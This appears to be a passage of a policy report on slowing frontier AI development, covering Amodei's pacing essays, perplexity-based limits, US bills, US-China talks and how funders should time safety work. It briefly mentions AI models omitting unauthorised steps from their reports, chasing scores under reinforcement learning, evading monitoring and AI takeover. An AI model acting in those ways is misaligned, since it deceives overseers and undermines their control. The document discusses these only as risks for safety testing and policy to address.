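Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, in his view, there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

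The September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian countries. Amodei considered the evaluators essential for verifying the other two steps, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. The government could block a dangerous model even before release. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei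 still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The tools for this plan partly exist. Companies have begun admitting evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the access has fallen short of what the companies promised, largely because they have trade secrets to protect. The waiting period requires distinguishing research that makes future models more capable from research that makes them safer, but one experiment can do both, as with the automated safety research discussed earlier.

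Anthropic's first steps show the difficulty. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can see the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. That is a fair criticism of the delay as evidence. The post accepts, though, that the company probably did delay something, since a false statement in its share prospectus would carry legal risk.

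In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI research speeds itself up. The figures below are medians from very wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting 60–90 days after every model improvement | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
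| Waiting 14 days, throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the rest of the company's research continues, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A wait that applies to each new AI model does more because it repeatedly slows the use of one model to speed up work on the next.

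Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research than block models that cross a capability threshold without good enough safeguards. The history of arms control somewhat supports this preference, since negotiators made the most progress when they limited things the other side could count. But an inspector would still need to distinguish a company's research from its work for customers.

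### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's criticism

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They explained that a company might want this because of what happened in September, when OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

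A limit of this kind presupposes a measure that works across companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. If the model gives the correct token *i* a probability *q*<sub>i</sub>, its average loss over *N* tokens is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(q<sub>i</sub>)

Pachocki's "log-perplexity" is the loss, L, because perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability is about 50%, but does not know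 what they will be.

The argument for this measure is that it might give a warning before anyone knows which ability to test for. Pachocki also proposed that companies not pass the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. So the proposal depends on an enabling project that nobody has finished, and it would give companies a strong commercial reason to finish it.

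Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, since it measures a model after pretraining and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. The table shows the figures for four OpenAI models from Kaplan's analysis, as reported by IT之家, with scores on a general index of capability.

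| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could easily game the measure and that limiting pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine several measures, including embedded auditors, a delay before internal use and tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

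Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan's figures are still a serious objection to a limit based mainly on loss. They are a weaker objection to using loss as a warning sign, because a model with unusually low loss might become much more capable than others after the same reinforcement learning.

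Companies' scores are also hard to compare. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which rivals can't use to test their own models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable. The article adds that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. An independent body could score every company's model on text it keeps secret, but the companies would have to agree and let it test unreleased models.

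### The bills in Congress

A law could make companies cooperate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the testing, so both need enough qualified testers and a test whose results can justify a refusal. Some testers already exist, but the unclear test result in the training decision example shows that the science of testing still needs much work.

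The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of AI development. Under the Act, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require human oversight of AI research and limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs companies use. Regulators could probably start with inputs such as chips, which they can count. Limiting capability growth would need the shared measure that OpenAI and Anthropic are still arguing about.

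Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it was signed, though emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem. But it would give the government time to hire evaluators and develop tests, and rules that started sooner might rely on tests that don't work.

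Votes may be harder to get than tools. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, four Republicans would have to join them. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, with every member voting.

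AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. In September, Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Those auditors could make a later law easier to enforce, whether or not Trump supports one.

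### Trump, Xi and the question of China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said AI should always remain under human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

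No existing tool could verify such a promise. Satellite images can't show whether an officer considered a target or just approved the software's suggestion, and neither army is likely to let the other inspect its command systems. The promise could still affect how each army designs its own procedures. Nobody can say which tools the "joint guardrails" need until the two governments say what those guardrails are.

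The two countries had already agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which needs little more than staff who will answer it. Before that month's dialogue, the Center for American Progress had argued that the two sides should explicitly begin discussing how to slow AI, even though nobody should expect a treaty. Inspections also have a modest precedent. *Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear facilities in China alongside Chinese regulators. That model might work for commercial data centres, though probably not for military ones.

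Some slowdowns may not need China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American advances so closely. Chinese developers learn from American models and from efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. According to the article, limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

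Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so an international deal is probably necessary. American inspectors in American companies could do most of the checking if a few extra months are enough, but if it takes a decade, verification inside China becomes one of the most valuable tools to build.

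### One decision above all others

Some people think that none of these plans is enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict some research until people know how to proceed safely.

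Their case starts with the stakes. Amodei himself has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Suppose that means everyone dies, and that a campaign adds one percentage point to the chance of a ban that removes the danger. With 8.2 billion people alive, the campaign would save about 20 million lives in expectation, far more than in any of the earlier examples, even though it will almost certainly fail.

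But the same stakes increase the value of more modest plans. If another campaign adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a waiting period, and the waiting period lowers the risk from 25% to 24%, the campaign saves about 16 million lives in expectation. The main disagreement is about whether slower development would lower the risk at all. Someone who thinks companies will build an uncontrollable system anyway, just a few months later, should put that reduction close to zero and concentrate on the ban.

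Supporters of a ban have a good reply to people who want to build the tools first. Governments can move quickly once they have decided, and Gorbachev's consent made inspections possible without a new device. A clear prohibition could also be easier to check than a changing limit, because inspectors who find a large cluster of chips training a model would not have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

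Even so, a ban would need verification for as long as it lasted. As training methods improve, a smaller cluster could produce a dangerous model, which helps explain why such a treaty would also restrict research. Research is much harder to monitor than data centres. Scher acknowledges that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is a problem, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists other drawbacks of its proposed treaty. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The paper argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

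### The case against slowing down

Opponents of an AI slowdown can argue that it would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each month of delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths.

For someone who thinks AI might kill everyone, a small reduction in risk would be enough to justify a month's delay. If a month's delay led to half a million deaths, about 0.006% of the world's population, it would break even, counting only people alive today, by lowering the risk of extinction by 0.006 percentage points. But many opponents don't believe a delay would lower the risk. Some think the danger is imaginary, and others think a slowdown would increase it by giving power to the wrong people.

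The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a version of the second argument. It argues that rules Anthropic can easily afford could crush a new competitor, and that an agreement among the leading AI companies to slow down would also protect them from one another. It also questions the evaluators' independence, reporting that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

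Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies at or near the frontier and by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. Some of it would remain, because any company that caught up with the leaders would immediately face the same costs with less money to pay them.

These opponents have a reason to be wary even of the tools. If leaders become more willing to slow AI once they can check that everyone else is slowing too, building the tools makes a slowdown more likely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster work on verification and keeping open the option of international cooperation, on the theory that governments are unlikely to regret having more choices. But someone who thinks a slowdown would be a disaster should count the higher chance of one against the tools, even if no government has yet decided to use them.

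## How to divide effort as the transition approaches

A funder who accepts that advisers and toolmakers need each other still has to decide whom to fund this year, and that depends heavily on timing. A verification device that takes engineers three years to build could be worth funding for talks five years away, but not for talks next spring.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason to leave work until later and four reasons to do it early.

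The reason to wait is that people see a distant problem less clearly than a close one, so they are more likely to work on the wrong part of it. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. That person might then learn that another risk was more serious, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

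Course setting means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if not. It is better done early because the correction then helps for longer. The same is true of self-improvement, such as learning a skill, gaining political influence or making an organisation run better. Growth means using effort now to get more people and money later. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.

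The remaining reason is serial depth, which means that some work has stages that must be done in order, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra workers don't shorten such a project much, so it has to start early. Ord was least sure about this effect, since business examples seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

He advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or helps the field gain academic respect.

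These effects don't correspond exactly to the direct and enabling approaches. Earning a chief executive's trust is a form of self-improvement, though it serves the direct approach. Building a device to verify one treaty is enabling work, but the builders are as nearsighted as any adviser, because the treaty may limit something the device can't measure.

### What survives of the 2014 advice

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among the most prominent researchers.

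The case for growing the movement depends most on a long wait before the transition. Forethought puts the effective altruism community's past growth at 10–25% a year. At 20% a year, a movement would grow 237-fold in thirty years but only 1.7-fold in three. Recruiting students is still worthwhile for someone who expects a long wait, but it is no longer better than almost every other option.

Nearsightedness matters less than it did, at least for the next few years. In 2014 nobody could have named the leading AI companies of 2026 or described their models. Now a researcher can test whether one of those models leaves unauthorised steps out of its reports. Nearsightedness is still a serious problem for anyone drafting the details of a treaty for 2040.

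Serial depth, the number of stages a project must complete one after another, probably matters more now than it did when AI seemed thirty years away. Building a better safety test requires collecting examples of bad behaviour, writing the test, trying it on several companies' models, and seeing it through at least one real decision. If each stage takes six months, the project takes two years, and doubling the budget won't cut that to one.

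It's hard to say whether Ord's advice was right for the decade it covered. When the essay drew attention again on the EA Forum in January 2026, one reader argued that the movement should have put more into growth, because it still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. But a critic made the good point in 2014 that doing interesting research is how a movement attracts people who want to do research, because only talking about it attracts people who like talking.

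### Cotton-Barratt's case for the early scenarios

Ord's essay treats the date of the danger as roughly known. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what changes if it isn't, and compared work for a world where AI comes "soon", within twenty years, with work for a world where it comes in the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem, S, relative to the later one, L, is:

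v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the chance of facing each problem, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, given nearsightedness. *r* is the total work people will do on a problem before they need the answer, and it favours the problem that gets less work. This assumes that if nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, going from 10 researcher-years to 20 should raise the chance of solving it about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra year then raises that chance about a hundred times as much for the smaller effort.

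Cotton-Barratt collected guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. So extra work on preparing for AI that comes soon looked about three times as valuable as extra work on preparing for AI that comes later, even though AI seemed much less likely to come soon.

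The guesses about total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the lowest guess makes work on the soon problem less than half as valuable as work on the later one, and the highest makes it ten times as valuable. A second version of the model, in which work today attracts more work later, also reverses the answer. It replaces the last two factors with the ratio of past work on the later problem to past work on the soon one. The median guess for that ratio was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem comes out about 50% more valuable.

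Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two versions and tentatively concluded that people were probably neglecting the early scenarios. One reason they neglect them is that few people want to spend twenty years on work that will most likely look like a waste of time afterwards.

### Lead time against nearsightedness

The choice between an adviser and a tool needs a different comparison, because the tool also has to be finished and adopted. Suppose the same money could pay for either. The direct gain is d × n, where *d* is how much the adviser would improve the chance of a good choice if today's understanding of the decision were perfect, and *n* is the discount for nearsightedness. The enabling gain is e × a × P. Here *e* is how much the tool would help if people used it, *a* is the chance that they adopt it, and *P* is the chance that the decision comes after the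 tool's lead time. With some invented numbers:

direct gain = 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012

enabling gain = 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.014

The tool's gain is slightly larger than the adviser's. If the tool takes longer to build, so that *P* falls to 0.5, its gain falls to 0.010, which is less than the adviser's. The two gains are equal when *P* is 0.6.

The formula overstates the tool's advantage in one respect, because it discounts only the adviser's gain for nearsightedness. Multiplying the tool's gain by even a mild discount of 0.8 reduces it from 0.014 to about 0.011, which is less than the adviser's. A general forecasting tool deserves a smaller discount than a device for one treaty. But the formula counts only one decision, and if the tool helped with a second, that would more than cancel the discount.

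Builders can also accept a lower *P* to raise *a*, the chance of adoption. If another year of work on security and a better interface raises *a* to 0.6 but lowers *P* to 0.5, the gain is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015, slightly better than releasing the tool earlier. A delay can therefore be worthwhile, though probably not for a company that needs the test this spring.

### Putting dates into the comparison

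Ord returned to timing in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), where he argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

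Even well-known advocates of short timelines are uncertain about them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median forecast of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gives it only a 28% chance of arriving before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, and a 10% chance of taking more than about 25 years.

The table uses both forecasts to estimate *P*, keeping the other invented numbers the same. The adviser's gain is 0.012 throughout.

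| Tool in use by | *P* from Ord's forecast | Tool's gain | *P* from Kokotajlo's forecast | Tool's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.72 | 0.014 |
| 2030–31 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 2037–38 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.24 | 0.005 |

Under both forecasts, a tool that is ready by early 2029 is a good choice and one that takes until 2037 is not. A funder's view of timelines matters most for projects that take four or five years, because the two forecasts lead to different conclusions about them.

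All these values of *P* are probably too high. The training decision that leads to transformative AI has to come before the AI itself, and companies already faced serious decisions in 2026. Ord also gave his numbers before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, and anyone whose timelines shortened after that should lower *P* further.

Ord uses the same reasoning to defend slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so writing one keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. His examples include Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members. His examples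 all succeeded, so they can't show how often slow projects succeed.

Long timelines also weaken part of the direct approach, since today's leaders may no longer be in charge. Ord concludes that people who take this possibility seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders.

Cotton-Barratt's ratio is less decisive with these dates than it was in 2015. If "soon" now means the next five years, Ord's forecast makes the ratio of probabilities 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose the total work ever done on AI safety grows by 20% a year, so that the total in 2038 is 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, times the total in 2031. With the old figure of 1.5 for relevance, the overall ratio is 0.25 × 1.5 × 3.6 = 1.35, which favours the soon problem. With 10% growth it is 0.73, which favours the later one, and with about 15% growth it favours neither. This is good evidence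 against putting all effort into either problem.

### Leverage in short and long timelines

Forethought's January 2026 note on timelines adds something these models leave out, which is how good the future would be if the work succeeded. It separates two kinds of impact:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

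Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, does more good if people would then use their freedom well. A project that makes the future fairer or wiser does nothing if AI takes over anyway.

Two of the note's contributors then estimated the value of a future without takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For 2027, one of them gave a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, a 97% chance of then avoiding other catastrophes, a 57% chance that people with good enough values have power, and a 50% chance of avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining. The product is 0.21. For 2035, the same four chances were 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, and their product is 0.27, or about 30% more. The other contributor put the difference between 2027 and 2035 at about 50%.

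Setting aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do equal good. These estimates are fragile, though. Lowering one of the 2035 figures from 65% to 50% would erase the first contributor's gap, and the note says that estimates made on a different day could have ranked short timelines higher.

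The note's practical advice is better supported. Researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Funders who want to prevent a takeover should plan for timelines closer to 2035, because on short timelines skilled people are scarcer than money, and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, the note tentatively suggests focusing on timelines as long as 2045, where it expects a better chance of avoiding a takeover.

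The note also gives a reason to do direct work early. People in AI safety currently have close links to the leading companies, and many work there. They would probably have less influence if a government took over AI development, and even less if China took the lead.

### Spending now or saving

Even if funders should aim at 2035, keeping most of their money until then could shrink the fraction of philanthropic funding they provide. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* makes this argument in response to MacAskill's suggestion that philanthropists could do more good by waiting and paying for AI labour that fully replaces human workers. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waited for that money to grow tenfold, other donors' AI shares would have grown too, and the $10 billion might be only 1% of a philanthropic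 total of $1 trillion a year.

That argument assumes that the other donors will give, and that what matters is a donor's share of the total. MacAskill could still be right if AI labour becomes good enough that nearly any amount of money buys useful research, though savings can't help with a decision that has already been made.

Savings can also disappear. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that funders should probably be spending more, and it named the FTX Foundation as one of the philanthropic organisations with a crucial role in reducing AI risk. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022.

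Some things are also hard to get late, however much a funder spends. *we need unhobbled donors* points out that organisations may need years to earn the trust of policymakers, journalists and AI companies. A funder who waits until 2029 could rent a million AI researchers and still have no one whom ministers trust.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has chosen to speed up its grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that most of the grants over $20 million the funder has ever made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. According to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to distribute about $1 billion of its main partner's money for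 AI work in 2026, and needs more staff to find and assess projects. In Ord's terms, training a good grantmaker is self-improvement, and it is worth doing now even if most of the money is distributed in 2030.

### When protective work has to come first

Waiting can also be dangerous when safety research becomes more productive over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Full-speed development would take 18 months, so the company has 30 months in total.

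By the end, the model's danger without any protection would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it 5.8 times. With all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises.

One solution is to do safety research first and start the original development path later, when more computing power is available. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which one version of this plan fulfills both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years'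 services.

The numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. The point about order doesn't depend on these numbers. Later research may be more productive, and less of it goes out of date, but a pause in month 20 can't undo a risk the company took in month 10. This is a reason for funders to support early work on protections that will still apply to stronger models, if there is a way to identify them.

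### How much for each approach

In a March 2025 Forethought essay on AI tools, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt proposed that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications. They thought the share could easily rise above half by the time those applications became "a big deal". One reason is that people can build tools in parallel, whereas would-be advisers compete to influence a few important decisions. Another is that AI will do a growing share of the work, so directing it well should achieve more than doing the same work by hand.

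Neither figure comes with a calculation. The 30% covers only part of the enabling approach, including automated alignment research but not, for example, a campaign for whistleblower protection. The stated condition for moving above half may be partly met, now that the best forecasting bots roughly match professionals. But a working tool increases the need for work on adoption more than the need for more builders.

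In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to prepare for AI arriving early. But he suspects that the people already working on the transition may have gone beyond hedging against short timelines to betting on them, and he would like their combined portfolio to include more projects that take five years or longer. He doesn't give percentages for either group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly favours investments that are useful in many scenarios, but says that many of its proposed preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

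*The crucible* focuses more on the risks of everyone picking the same priority. People who worry only about losing control of AI might keep it so tightly contained that nobody can build the new institutions the transition needs. Those who worry only about human coups might spread power so widely that misaligned AI becomes harder to stop. An exclusive focus on useful technology could become a general policy of acceleration. Cotton-Barratt proposes that individuals and organisations specialise while the community as a whole stays balanced.

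This makes it a bad idea for each funder to divide its budget by a fixed percentage. If Coefficient Giving already pays for ten safety tests, a small foundation could spend its whole budget on getting one of them used, and the overall mix would improve. But the foundation needs to know what others are funding, which is harder when grants are growing this fast.

### A carbon tax and a research subsidy

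Climate economics has a worked example of combining a restriction with support for a better alternative. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs, such as solar power or coal. Scientists improve whichever technology is more profitable to work on. If coal starts well ahead, improving it is more profitable, so it gets further ahead.

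In simplified form, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is:

clean profit / dirty profit = (1 + q) × (1 + τ)<sup>ε</sup> × (A<sub>c</sub>/A<sub>d</sub>)<sup>σ−1</sup>

Here *q* is a subsidy for clean research and τ is a carbon tax. A<sub>c</sub> and A<sub>d</sub> are the levels of clean and dirty technology, ε measures how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones, and σ rises with ε. Scientists switch to clean technology when the ratio passes 1.

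Suppose ε is 2.5, σ is 2 and dirty technology is four times as advanced as clean technology. Without a subsidy, the government needs a carbon tax of 74% to make the two kinds of research equally profitable. A subsidy that doubles the profit from clean research cuts the necessary tax to 32%. If the government waits until dirty technology is eight times as advanced, the tax must be 74% even with the subsidy.

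The best policy in the full model uses both the tax, which reduces pollution now, and the subsidy, which changes what scientists invent. When clean inputs can replace dirty ones easily enough, both can end once clean technology is far enough ahead. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2011) estimate that using a tax alone would cost the equivalent of 0.95–2.7% of consumption, and a ten-year delay 0.05–8.75%, depending on the assumptions.

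For AI, the tax is like a limit on dangerous development or liability for its harms, and the subsidy is like funding for protective tools. The comparison supports using both, and starting before the gap widens. A very strict limit might eventually push companies to invent better safety tests, but it would be an expensive way to get them.

The analogy fails because a safety test can't replace a frontier model the way solar power can replace coal. The test may even make the model more attractive, because a company that can show a model is safe can sell it to hospitals and banks. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) explains that when clean and dirty inputs are poor enough substitutes, better clean technology can increase the use of the dirty input. So funding for AI safety tools may never make limits unnecessary, whereas the climate subsidy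 eventually does.

The basic climate model also separates clean research from dirty research, whereas one experiment can make AI both safer and more capable. The model includes only one government. With two countries, a carbon tax in one can move dirty production to the other, just as limits on American AI companies might help Chinese ones. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous also describe research in which progress on geoengineering lowers expected future carbon taxes and so discourages clean innovation today. Similarly, a half-finished AI tool can give leaders an excuse for delay.

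### A staged plan for one funder

The shares below are for a hypothetical foundation that has $20 million a year and wants to improve decisions like the training decision. It doesn't know which of the three paths AI will take, and no usable safety test exists yet. The shares are rough judgements and assume that other funders aren't already covering one of the columns.

| Situation | Building tools | Getting them adopted | Particular decisions | Held back |
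|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable tool yet | 50% | 15% | 25% | 10% |
| A tool works but few people use it | 20% | 45% | 25% | 10% |
| An important decision is months away | 5% | 25% | 65% | 5% |

At the start, the foundation spends $10 million a year on building. Most of that goes to two teams working on different versions of the test, and some goes to an independent group that tries to fool both versions. Another $3 million pays for people to find out who writes each company's safety report and what that person would need in order to include a new result. The foundation spends $5 million on advisers and decision procedures, even though no decision is imminent, because trust takes years to earn. The remaining $2 million is for unforeseen opportunities.

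Money should move from building the test to getting it adopted when it catches faults that companies' existing tests miss, on models the test's builders have never seen, and a second team gets the same result. It is also a good sign if a safety team keeps using the test after a free trial ends. Press coverage and a record benchmark score are much weaker signs. If an ordinary AI model starts doing the job equally well, the foundation should stop paying for special software and spend the money on getting that model used.

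If the test works but safety teams still ignore it, the foundation should find out why before paying for a better version. The obstacle may be a lawyer who worries about creating written evidence of danger, and another year of engineering won't resolve that worry.

Effort should start shifting towards particular decisions when there are signs of when they will be made. A company might announce that it can't rule out a dangerous capability in its next model, as OpenAI did in August 2026, or reserve the chips for a much larger training run. A committee might schedule a vote on an AI bill, or two governments might agree on a date for talks. A shorter gap between models is also a warning, especially if AI is doing most of the research, because the next decision may then come much sooner than the timing of the last few suggests.

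The balance changes because advisers can see a decision better as it gets closer. In the earlier comparison, if the discount for nearsightedness improves from 0.6 to 0.9, the direct gain rises from 0.012 to 0.018. A new tool then needs a 90% chance of being ready in time to match that gain, up from 60%. Few new projects could meet that standard with six months left. Adoption still gets a quarter of the budget because a finished test might need only a few weeks of help before a company can use it.

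AI companies often make dramatic announcements, so false alarms are a danger. If the foundation stopped funding its tool builders after each one, it would never finish a tool. It could release the money it has held back after any single sign that the transition is near, but wait for a second, independent sign before moving the rest. It should also keep funding a project that is two months from completion when the decision is four months away.

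Different decisions will be at different stages. In the same month, the foundation might be helping a company interpret a test result before a training run planned for the spring, persuading state regulators to adopt that test, and paying engineers to build a verification device for a treaty that may be ten years off. Setting a separate timetable for each decision makes more sense than declaring that the whole field has moved from building tools and institutions to influencing decisions.

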